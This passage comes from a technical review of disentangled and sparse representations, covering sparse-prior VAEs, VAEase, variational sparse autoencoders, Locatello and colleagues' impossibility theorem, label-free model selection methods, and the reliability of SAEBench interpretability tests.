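Each latent was divided by its standard deviation over the data set before the sparsity score was computed, so that latents that are inactive for every image would not raise the score. For example, without this step, the means of an ordinary variational model with ten active latents and 40 inactive ones would score about 0.74, although the model uses the same ten latents for every image. After the division, they would score about 0.23, the same as 50 independent Gaussian values. A code that matched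 the sparse prior exactly would score about 0.42.

The sparse prior made the codes substantially sparser than the Gaussian prior did when the extra penalty was applied, but the gain was much smaller without it (α = 0). The sparse prior did not generally harm reconstruction, although very large values of α made reconstruction slightly worse. Raising β made reconstruction worse much faster. A β that was too low or too high also reduced sparsity.

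On Fashion-MNIST, the model mostly used different latents for trousers, dresses and shirts. Changing one latent moved trouser legs apart, and changing another altered the sleeves of T-shirts, dresses and coats. These examples are encouraging, but the dataset has no list of true factors to score them against.

### A prior with exact zeros, and class labels

A spike-and-slab prior goes further and makes each latent exactly zero with probability 1 − ρ. For each input, the encoder outputs a probability pⱼ that latent j is on, as well as its mean and standard deviation. The expected L0 for that input is the sum of the pⱼ, and each latent adds to the KL term

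pⱼ · ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) + pⱼ log( pⱼ / ρ ) + (1 − pⱼ) log( (1 − pⱼ) / (1 − ρ) )

The first part is the usual Gaussian formula, weighted by the probability that the latent is on. The rest penalizes departures of that probability from ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a latent that is certainly off adds 0.11 nats to the KL term, and one that is certainly on adds 2.30 nats before it stores any value. Storing about one decimal digit, as in the earlier example, adds another 2.30 nats. Having more active latents than expected under the prior therefore directly increases a model's KL term.

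In *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025) modify Variational Sparse Coding, a 2019 model with this prior. They argue that two images of the same class may use different latents, which makes it hard to say what a latent means for the class. To address this, they add a loss term that requires class labels. For every pair of images in a class, it compares the two sets of on-probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. A latent with a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for the other adds 0.37 to the loss, and one with equal probabilities adds nothing.

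On MNIST digits, the new model's active latents formed a consistent pattern within a class, while the original model's did not. One latent controlled stroke thickness for all ten digits. Another was active mainly for 4 and 9 and moved the point where their strokes cross. On Fashion-MNIST, one latent changed the heel on boots, sandals and sneakers.

The consistent patterns are weak evidence because the new loss directly encourages them. The loss would also be zero if every image used the same latents, so any differences between classes must come from the rest of the training. The similarity between related classes, such as the three kinds of shoe, is more informative because the loss does not encourage it. Even so, the evidence is limited to average activation patterns, correlations between classes and selected decoded images. The original model also had a latent for the size of the lower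 loop in the digits 3 and 5, so a model can learn features of this kind without class labels.

### VAEase

Lu and colleagues keep the Gaussian prior and change what the decoder receives. Their model, VAEase, removes the noise of unused latents before it reaches the decoder. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder outputs μ and σ for each latent, and the model draws z = μ + σε as usual.
2. The model multiplies each latent by 1 − σ.
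3. The decoder reconstructs the input from the result, (1 − σ)z.

An unused latent has σ near 1, so the decoder receives almost zero. A latent that stores a precise value has σ near 0 and passes through almost unchanged. The encoder computes σ separately for each input, so a latent can be off for one input and on for another. The change adds no parameters.

For a linear decoder with weights wⱼ on latent j, noise with standard deviation σ in that latent adds σ²‖wⱼ‖² to the squared error of an ordinary VAE, and σ²(1 − σ)²‖wⱼ‖² in VAEase. If ‖wⱼ‖ = 1, an unused latent (σ = 1) adds 1 in the ordinary VAE and 0 in VAEase. The VAEase term peaks at 0.0625, when σ = 0.5, so the added error is smaller for latents that are clearly on (σ near 0) or clearly off (σ near 1).

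Giving σ to the decoder as an extra input would not work, because the decoder could reconstruct the whole input from σ alone, and the KL term would add only a bounded penalty for this.

Lu and colleagues prove that VAEase can find the right number of latents for each input, under these assumptions:

- The data lie on several smooth surfaces, and each surface can be flattened onto ordinary coordinates without tearing.
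- Each surface holds a positive share of the data, and none of that share is concentrated on a lower-dimensional part of it.
- The encoder's means and the decoder's outputs cannot change arbitrarily fast.
- The model has at least as many latents as the dimensions of all the surfaces added together.

As the decoder's learned noise variance s² goes to zero, so does the reconstruction error of the solutions with the lowest possible loss. For almost every input, these solutions use exactly as many active latents as the surface containing that input has dimensions. Ordinary variational autoencoders tend to use as many active latents for every input as all the surfaces have dimensions in total.

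The theorem covers only the number of active latents, so a code that mixes factors can still have the right count. The fourth assumption is also demanding for language models. If any two of 100 concepts can appear together, the data lie on 4,950 planes whose dimensions add up to 9,900. A sparse code could represent them with 100 latents, but the theorem applies only to models with at least 9,900 latents.

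The proof also shows how closely two of the three numbers are related. At small s², the KL term of the best solution is approximately

(average number of active latents) × ½ log(1/s²)

plus an amount that stays bounded. With s² = 0.0001, each active latent costs about 4.6 nats. For a given s², a low KL term and a low active count are then nearly the same result, so reporting both adds little evidence.

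A second theorem shows that, for a single input and a linear decoder with known perpendicular directions, VAEase has only one minimum, apart from changes of sign, while a deterministic sparse autoencoder with D input dimensions can have 2^D minima. This suggests that VAEase is easier to train, though the theorem leaves out the hardest part of training, which is learning those directions.

### Counts and errors in the VAEase experiments

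Lu and colleagues first tested the count on two artificial data sets. One had 500,000 points on three flat four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. The other had four curved surfaces, with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, in a 100-dimensional space. For each surface, they averaged each latent's σ over new test points, or its absolute value in the deterministic models. They then split the latents into active and inactive at the threshold that made the two groups most uniform.

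| Model | Flat subspaces (truth: 4, 4, 4) | Curved surfaces (truth: 5, 5, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| Sparse autoencoder, logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

All the models had negligible reconstruction error, so it could not distinguish them. The ordinary variational model used 13 latents for every flat subspace, close to the total of 12 for all three. TopK used four latents per input, but which four varied within a subspace, so the count for the whole subspace was higher. L0 would not have shown this variation because it counts the latents active for each input.

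Real data have no known dimensions, so the next comparison uses reconstruction error and the number of active latents, where lower is better for both. The language-model data were about 2.1 million activation vectors of 512 numbers each, taken from a Pythia model. The text data were 200,000 embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) of Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the reconstruction error, then the average number of active latents.

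| Data | L1 penalty | Logarithmic penalty | TopK | Ordinary variational | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4 / 19.1 | 9.84 / 18.5 | 10.1 / 16.0 | 9.81 / 18.0 | 9.71 / 16.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.69 / 19.0 | 8.95 / 17.8 | 8.11 / 15.0 | 8.42 / 18.1 | 8.39 / 12.4 |
| Language-model activations | 46.2 / 38.2 | 45.1 / 58.2 | 45.1 / 30.0 | 48.0 / 87.9 | 39.5 / 22.5 |
| Text embeddings | 0.224 / 61.9 | 0.230 / 56.0 | 0.217 / 30.0 | 0.277 / 90.0 | 0.187 / 16.7 |

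On the language-model activations, VAEase had 12% less error than TopK with a quarter fewer active latents. The results on images were closer, and TopK had the lowest error on Fashion-MNIST.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. They include only one point per model on each data set instead of a full sparsity–reconstruction curve. The L1 model's count of active latents depends on the threshold, because there is no clear gap between its active and inactive latent values. The models had only 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations, whereas sparse autoencoders for language models usually have many more latents than input dimensions.

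Lu and colleagues also made a version of MNIST with at most 16 underlying dimensions by training an image generator that turns 16 random numbers into a digit. VAEase used an average of 14.93 active latents for these images. Two methods that estimate the dimension from a diffusion model gave 106 and 170.

The sets of active latents varied less than the motivation for VAEase might suggest. Lu and colleagues counted the latents that were active for one image but not for another. On MNIST, the average was 0.31 for two images of the same digit and 0.49 for different digits, out of about 16 active latents, so the active set was nearly fixed. On Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 0.68 for the same type of clothing and 2.11 for different types, so the active latents depended more on class. The model was trained without these labels, which makes the result more convincing than similar patterns from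 a loss that rewards them. The result is evidence that the active latents are related to class, but it doesn't show whether each latent holds one factor.

### Adding noise before top-k selection

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) combined the two approaches with an encoder that draws a noisy code and then keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values. They hoped that the noise would limit how much each latent could store and so push the autoencoder towards more general features. They trained on activations from a one-layer language model, using 2,048 latents and k = 256, with 13 random seeds for most settings.

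Public versions of this model fix σ at 1 and, despite the name, do not sample. The KL term then reduces to ½‖μ‖², so the model is a TopK autoencoder with an L2 penalty on its latents. Two programs for this loss at first gave clearly different results. Baker and Li traced the difference to five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder. After they matched all five, the average variance explained by the two programs differed by only 0.0003.

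The L2 penalty does not favour one latent per factor, because it is lower when duplicate latents share a direction. A single latent of size c adds c² to the penalty, while two latents with the same direction and half the size add c²/2 in total. The penalty also made latents fire more evenly, but reconstruction got worse. In the plain TopK model, about 75% of latents fired at less than a tenth of the average rate, and the model explained 0.900 of the variance. With the penalty, almost no latents fired that rarely, and the variance explained fell to 0.846.

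When the model learned σ and sampled, the variance explained fell much further, to 0.329 with β = 0.0001 and to zero by β = 0.01. Removing the KL term raised it only from 0.329 to 0.351, which recovers 3.9% of the 0.571 lost. Baker and Li attribute the other 96.1% to sampling.

Sampling does so much damage because the noise can change which latents are kept. Suppose a model keeps two latents, and the three largest means are 0.90, 0.41 and 0.40. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 makes the last two almost equally likely to be kept. In a trained TopK model without noise, the typical gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was only 0.0001, while the smallest σ that the variational model allowed was 0.05.

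Because there are so many latents, the noise affects the selection of more than just the borderline ones. At σ = 0.22, about 80 of 1,792 latents with a mean of zero would exceed 0.45 in absolute value by chance. In a model that began training with this much noise, 24% of the selected latents had a mean of zero, so noise alone had selected them. Two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 selected latents, compared with the 32 expected if latents were selected at random.

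Baker and Li then varied the initial noise and measured how much the chosen latents overlapped between two passes, dividing the number chosen in both by the number chosen in either.

| Initial σ | TopK: variance explained | TopK: overlap | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |
| 0.22 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
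| 0.14 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 268 |
| 0.05 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
| No noise | 0.900 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 270 |

For TopK, reconstruction and overlap rose together, and BatchTopK behaved similarly. For JumpReLU, however, strong noise moved L0 away from the target of 256, and where L0 was steady, overlap stayed near 0.71 while reconstruction kept improving. At the lowest noise, JumpReLU lost nearly as much variance explained as TopK (0.136 versus 0.151), even though its selection of latents was much more consistent. Unstable selection therefore can't be the only reason sampling lowers variance explained. Noise in the values of the selected latents probably matters too.

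The 96.1% figure also seems specific to this training setup. Without a KL term, the loss has no term that favors noise, so the encoder could have reduced σ to its minimum of 0.05. Models initialized with σ at 0.05 explained 0.749 of the variance, far more than the 0.351 that Baker and Li got by removing the KL term. Training apparently left much of the initial noise in place, perhaps because it lasted only 10,000 steps.

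### Where the two studies disagree

Baker and Li conclude that their variational version does not improve on existing sparse autoencoders, while Lu and colleagues report that theirs, VAEase, does better, but the two designs differ. An unused latent in a variational model has σ near 1, which makes it one of the noisiest. A top-k rule based on noisy values, as in Baker and Li's model, is therefore likely to select latents that carry no information, and a higher β makes this worse by pushing more latents towards σ = 1. VAEase has no top-k step and multiplies unused latents by nearly zero.

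The studies' findings on unmodified noise agree. Lu and colleagues' ordinary variational autoencoder had the highest error and the most active latents on language-model activations. Baker and Li's result for fixed variance is also consistent with VAEase, because VAEase requires σ to vary across latents and inputs.

Baker and Li's result conflicts with the VAEase result if it means that sampling always ruins the reconstruction of language-model activations, because VAEase samples its codes and still had a lower error than the deterministic models in the same comparison. One possible reason is that VAEase learns the decoder's noise variance. As this variance falls, the loss penalizes reconstruction errors more heavily, which increases the pressure on the encoder to reduce the noise in its active latents.

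The experiments differ in scale, which makes it hard to draw further conclusions. The VAEase experiment used 300 latents with about 22 active, while Baker and Li used 2,048 with 256 active, on a different language model. Baker and Li mention VAEase but did not test it, and they warn that their results cover one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one sparsity level. They suggest a spike-and-slab prior or a method that trains the selection step to handle noise. Running VAEase with their 2,048 latents would test more directly whether it keeps its advantage when the code is wider than the input.

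## Whether the three numbers can pick out the more disentangled model

A researcher who trains several autoencoders on unlabelled data could use reconstruction error, the KL term or the number of active latents to choose the most disentangled one, if any of these reliably tracked disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues ran the largest test of this for variational autoencoders. They also proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the factors, so these numbers can identify the disentangled model only under some further assumption.

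### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that two or more independent factors, each with a continuous distribution, generate the data. Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many invertible maps turn these factors into new variables that have exactly the same joint distribution but are completely mixed, so that changing any one factor changes all the new variables. The proof builds such a map in four steps:

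1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the standard Gaussian value at that percentile.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. Independent standard Gaussians remain independent standard Gaussians.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

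For example, suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have values 0.9 and 0.5. The inverse normal CDF maps them to 1.28 and 0, a 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and −0.91, and the normal CDF maps the results to new variables with values 0.82 and 0.18. If the first factor drops to 0.5 and the second stays the same, both new variables change to 0.5.

A program could reverse the map and draw the same images, with the same frequencies, from the new variables. We therefore cannot tell from the images which set of variables is the true one, and a method that recovers one set perfectly recovers the other only in mixed form. Noiseless codes for the two sets would also have the same reconstruction error and equally independent latents.

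The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of data, but not one that works on a particular kind. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others. These biases make training settle on one solution, which is the right one only if the data suit them. For example, the diagonal encoder's preference for perpendicular directions helps only on suitable data. Locatello and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem may not surprise specialists, because Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result in 1999.

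The factors in dSprites are discrete, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the same ambiguity exists. All combinations of factor values are equally common, so we could shuffle which combination goes with which image and the factors would still be independent. Most of these shuffled codes would be very hard for a network to learn, which is an inductive bias.

### The experiment with 12,600 models

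To test how well the biases of existing models work, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder. Four were the β-VAE, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE and AnnealedVAE, their name for Burgess and colleagues' method of gradually raising the allowed KL. The other two, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, penalise latents for being correlated or for having a variance other than 1. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means and DIP-VAE-II to its random draws.

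Locatello and colleagues trained each of the six methods at six regularisation strengths, such as β from 1 to 16 or a final KL target from 5 to 100 nats, with 50 random seeds per strength. The seven data sets were dSprites and its three harder variants, Shapes3D, Small NORB and Cars3D. This makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models. All of them had ten latents, a Bernoulli decoder and the same convolutional network. They scored the models with the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP, modularity and DCI disentanglement.

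For each data set, they then calculated the rank correlation between each of these scores and each of four numbers that don't require labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full loss with β = 1, and the total correlation. A rank correlation is 1 if the two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that choosing a model by these numbers is unlikely to work in practice.

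A number that correlates with disentanglement on only some data sets is of little use, because a researcher without labels cannot tell whether a new data set is one of them. The KL term is even less informative in AnnealedVAE, where the researcher sets its value in advance.

The experiment did not include the number of active latents, so it provides no direct evidence about the third label-free number.

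### How much depends on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues also measured how well the training choices predict the scores. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and regularisation strength together 59%. They attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. These shares differ greatly between data sets. The table shows their results averaged over the six scores.

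| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Small NORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |

On Noisy-dSprites and Cars3D, choosing the best method and strength would still leave most of the variation in scores. Some of this remaining variation comes from errors in estimating the scores rather than from differences between codes. The method accounts for a large share of the variation on Scream-dSprites, perhaps partly because AnnealedVAE performed poorly there.

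No method was consistently the best, and no rule for choosing the regularization strength worked across data sets. On Cars3D, a model with a good random seed and a bad strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good strength. Comparing two methods with one training run each is therefore close to useless.

### Total correlation and the agreement between scores

Most of these methods try to make the latents independent, and they largely succeeded for the random draws, whose total correlation generally fell as the strength increased. But the total correlation of the means generally rose. DIP-VAE-I was the clear exception because its loss directly penalises correlated means. Inactive latents, which Bonheme and Grzes later identified as the cause, probably explain much of this trend, since a stronger penalty makes more latents inactive.

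Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation by fitting a single Gaussian to 10,000 codes. This captures only linear correlation, so a high value shows dependence, but the value can also be low when the dimensions depend on each other nonlinearly. Even a better estimate would not detect mixtures like those in the theorem.

Disagreement between the disentanglement scores could explain at most part of the lack of a pattern. No number can correlate strongly with several scores that conflict, but all the scores except modularity were strongly correlated on three of the seven data sets (dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites). They were only mildly correlated on the other four. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were especially similar, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement.

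A more serious limitation is that the experiment covered only one architecture, one type of reconstruction error and mostly artificial images with independent factors. Michlo and colleagues later showed that changing the reconstruction loss can greatly change disentanglement, so the correlations might differ with another loss. But different correlations would not help a researcher much unless they followed the same pattern on every data set.

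### Borrowing settings from labelled data

If no label-free number works, a researcher could find good settings on a labelled data set such as dSprites and use them on unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times. In each trial, they randomly picked a seed, a data set and a disentanglement score, and found the method and strength that scored highest. They then compared a model with the same settings but a different seed to a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the selected settings was at least as good.

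| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance would give about 50%, so the 80.7% shows that the settings matter, but reaching it requires labels for the data set the researcher wants to use. Even then, the selected settings do worse than a random model about a fifth of the time. The most relevant figure for someone with unlabelled data and no settled definition of disentanglement is 54.9%, which is barely better than chance. However, good settings did transfer between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which differ only in colour.

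### Comparing models with one another

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) responded with a label-free method that worked considerably better on many of the same trained models. Their unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR) measures whether models trained with different seeds learn the same latents. They assume that disentangled models resemble one another while entangled models differ. They base this on Rolínek and colleagues' account of the diagonal encoder, which implies that successful runs should reach the same solution, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

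UDR works as follows:

1. Train models with several settings and several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. For each pair, encode the same images with both models and fill in a table of how strongly each latent of one model is related to each latent of the other. The entries are absolute values of either rank correlations or weights from a lasso regression.
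4. Give the pair a high score if each active latent has one strong partner, and take the median over all of a model's pairs.

In the fourth step, the contribution of each active latent is

(largest entry)² / (sum of entries)

taken over its row or column of the table. A latent counts as active if its share of the KL term is above 0.01, so the method uses the KL term to decide which latents to compare. Suppose two models encode the same two factors, each in its own latent. The largest entry is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If one of the models has a code rotated by 45 degrees, each latent has a correlation of about 0.7 with both latents of the other model, and the score falls to 0.49/1.4 = 0.35.

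But if both models have the same rotation, the score is 1 again. UDR and comparing seeds by MCC both have this weakness, which matters most on data where the diagonal encoder consistently aligns with the wrong directions.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models. Its average rank correlation with four supervised scores was 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. The supervised scores correlated with one another only slightly more strongly, at 0.67 on average. UDR did nearly as well with five comparisons per model as with many more. On dSprites, its correlation with the β-VAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45.

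This is good evidence that label-free selection can beat chance, and it narrows Locatello and colleagues' conclusion. It does not contradict their theorem, because UDR relies on the biases of a particular family of models. The rankings include models with different settings, so part of the correlation may come from identifying good settings rather than good seeds.

Where UDR and the supervised scores disagreed, Duan and colleagues changed one latent at a time and looked at the decoded images. One β-TCVAE and one β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores, 0.774 and 0.751, but UDR scores of 0.444 and 0.607, and the β-VAE looked more disentangled. Such examples give UDR some support, but the people who judged the images had also designed UDR. Another test didn't rely on visual judgment. It used fairness, measured by how much a classifier's predictions change when a sensitive factor changes. UDR had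 an average correlation of 0.8 with fairness, compared with 0.72 for the supervised scores.

UDR cannot find one disentangled model among many entangled ones, because no other model's latents would match its own. It also does not penalise missing factors, so models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than those that learn all of them, because existing methods tend to get cleaner latents by leaving factors out. Duan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing models that have the same number of active latents.

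The number of inactive latents might itself be informative. Models other than DIP-VAE-I averaged about three inactive latents out of ten. In the examples that Duan and colleagues show, the models with high UDR scores have many inactive latents, while many of those with low scores have none. This could be a reason to distrust a model that uses every latent, but the examples were selected, and the pattern may arise partly because UDR favours models with fewer factors.

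### Comparing training histories and scoring single models

Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, compare how models train instead of the codes they learn. They hypothesise that settings that lead to disentanglement also make training proceed similarly from different starting points. For each setting, they train several models and record how the decoder's hidden units respond to a fixed set of images after every epoch. They calculate which images produce similar responses, and place the images from all the models on a common map. They measure the distance between each pair of models with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions match. A low average distance means training was stable.

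On dSprites, the rank correlation between this ranking and the supervised ones was 0.54 to 0.60 with five seeds per setting and 0.60 to 0.69 with 25. Although these figures look similar to UDR's, the task was easier because Holtz and colleagues rank settings by their average supervised score, which removes most of the differences between seeds. Their method can be used to choose a β and a code size, but not to choose which of the resulting models to keep.

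One result from Holtz and colleagues is also hard to interpret. Distances were lowest for models with four latents, which matches the four factors they count in dSprites. But for a fixed number of latents, distances generally rose with β. They say this agrees with earlier work, but they interpret a larger distance as less stable training, and earlier work mostly associated a higher β with better disentanglement.

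PIPE, a score from *DAVA* (2023), needs only one model. *DAVA* tested it on three data sets against UDR, which compares sets of models, and against reconstruction error as a trivial baseline. PIPE correlated positively with the FactorVAE score, MIG and DCI, and more strongly overall than the baselines did. UDR performed poorly on MPI3DToy, a data set of robot arm images.

PIPE had low or even negative correlations with UDR. *DAVA* takes this to mean that PIPE measures a different aspect of disentanglement. That may be right, but a researcher without labels can then end up choosing a different model depending on which method they use, and both methods have some support. UDR's weak result on MPI3DToy suggests that its success on dSprites and Shapes3D may not carry over to more realistic images.

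### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

Another response to the theorem is to specify assumptions under which training must find the true factors. Locatello and colleagues themselves recommend using extra information, such as which images belong together or the order of frames in a video. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* does this with pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. In its example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" share the shape and the object but differ in the other three concepts.

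The autoencoder receives the difference between the two activation vectors and has one latent for each concept that can change. The paper proves two results, which rely on the following assumptions:

- The language model's activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that can change are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than activation dimensions.
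- The changes in the data are varied enough to span every combination of these concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes also have a continuous distribution.

Under the first three assumptions, an autoencoder with the lowest possible reconstruction error recovers the concept changes only up to an invertible linear map, so each latent may still mix many of them. If the fourth assumption also holds and L0 is limited to the true average number of changed concepts, only the order and scale of the latents remain undetermined. The proof shows that the best solution has zero reconstruction error and that any mixing would raise L0 above the limit.

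Suppose there are two concepts. Only the first changes in a third of the pairs, only the second changes in another third, and both change in the rest, so the true L0 is 4/3. A code rotated by 45 degrees has two non-zero latents for almost every pair, so its L0 is 2 and the limit on L0 excludes it. If the two concepts always changed together, the rotated and unrotated codes would both have an L0 of 2, and the data could not distinguish them.

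In this setting, zero reconstruction error and the correct L0 together guarantee disentanglement, although neither does alone. This is the most favourable result for the label-free numbers, but it is hard to use as a test. The true L0 is unknown for real text, the error is never exactly zero, and *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* replaces L0 with the sum of absolute values during training. The guarantee does not extend to ordinary sparse autoencoders, which encode whole activations that may contain far more concepts than dimensions. Taking the difference between paired activations helps because concepts that stay the same within a pair cancel out.

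### Extending the argument to sparse autoencoders

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the impossibility argument to interpretability research on language models. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim: that two things are associated, that changing one changes the other, and that a particular outcome would have been different if something had changed. Evidence for a claim of one kind does not establish a claim of the next kind.

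Low reconstruction error and sparsity, the usual evidence for a sparse autoencoder, are weak evidence that its latents are the model's concepts. They show that the autoencoder has found a sparse set of directions that describes the activations well, but the claim about concepts also requires that set to be the only one. Even if people can interpret every latent, another set of latents might fit equally well and be equally easy to interpret.

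The evidence also limits what a researcher can recover, because it may not reveal every difference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a data set, no analysis of that data can separate them.

Locatello and colleagues, among others, are cited in support of the claim about uniqueness, for the result that latents cannot be recovered without labels unless there is additional structure. That condition matters because sparsity is additional structure. A concept that is absent from most texts has a value of exactly zero most of the time, so its distribution has a spike at zero. The theorem assumes continuous distributions. The first step of its proof converts values to percentiles to make their distribution uniform, which doesn't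 work when there is a spike. Rotating a sparse code also usually raises L0, as in the example with two concepts, so L0 can usually be used to distinguish the mixed code from the separate one.

The results of Locatello and colleagues are a reason to doubt numbers computed without labels in general, but they cannot show whether L0 and reconstruction error together identify the better sparse autoencoder. All 12,600 models were variational autoencoders with ten latents, trained on images in which every factor always has a value. Locatello and colleagues did not measure L0, which would have been ten for practically every input.

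*Causality is Key* is still right that low error and sparsity do not establish uniqueness, but work on sparse autoencoders provides better evidence for this claim. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's two-feature example, a code that mixes the features can score perfectly on both measures. Korznikov and colleagues' four autoencoders had the same L0 and similar errors but recovered very different shares of the features.

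## Whether sparse-autoencoder benchmarks measure disentanglement

Researchers don't have a full list of a language model's concepts, but they can label a few, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes, and check how the latents represent those. SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues, does this in several ways. Two of its eight tests measure loss recovered and absorption, a third tests removing knowledge of biology from a language model, and the other five bear more directly on disentanglement.

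### What the tests do

Sparse probing starts with a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French. The researcher finds the k latents that differ most between texts with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, high accuracy means a single latent holds the concept, which is completeness in the DCI framework. High accuracy is weaker evidence that the latent holds only that concept, because the classifier's accuracy does not fall if the latent also fires on something that never appears in the test texts.

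In automated interpretation, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions. This comes closest to testing whether each latent represents one factor, although a latent that activates on two unrelated topics can still score well if the description lists both.

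RAVEL tests the effect of editing the code. The language model reads a prompt about Paris, and the researcher replaces some of the latent values with those for Tokyo, using a trained mask to choose the latents. The cause score measures whether the intended attribute changes, for example whether the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in. The isolation score measures whether the other attributes stay the same, for example whether the model still outputs French as the city's language. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

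Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose its training data contain only male doctors and female nurses, so it can use gender to predict profession. The researcher sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on people whose gender and profession are unrelated. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 95%, the score is 10/25 = 0.4. A high score requires a small group of latents to hold most of the information about gender.

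Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classifiers, for example one for each of four professions. The researcher zeroes the N latents that matter most to the "nurse" classifier. If that classifier's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the other three falls by an average of 2, the score for nurses is 0.18. The full score is the average over all the professions, and it is high only if different concepts depend on different latents.

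SCR and TPP allow a group of latents for each concept, which is a looser standard than one latent per factor. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report results for groups of 20.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. For L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight tests, although TopK and BatchTopK had better sparsity–reconstruction curves. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretation for every design. But it also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR for most of the other designs. They suspect that feature splitting is the cause, and conclude that a good sparsity–reconstruction curve is necessary but not sufficient.

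The results also depend on the language model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR appeared on Gemma-2-2B but not on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts less clearly.

### Noise, training and similar models

These results are only meaningful if the tests are reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited the five tests and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

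Chanin first ran each test five times on the same public autoencoder, changing only the random seed, so any difference between scores was noise. The last column shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, with one run each, for 95% confidence that they really differ.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
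| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. RAVEL's disentanglement score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the cause and isolation scores it averages had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If those two scores had varied independently, their average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.013. They must therefore have moved in opposite directions, probably because a mask that changes the intended attribute more often also disturbs the others more.

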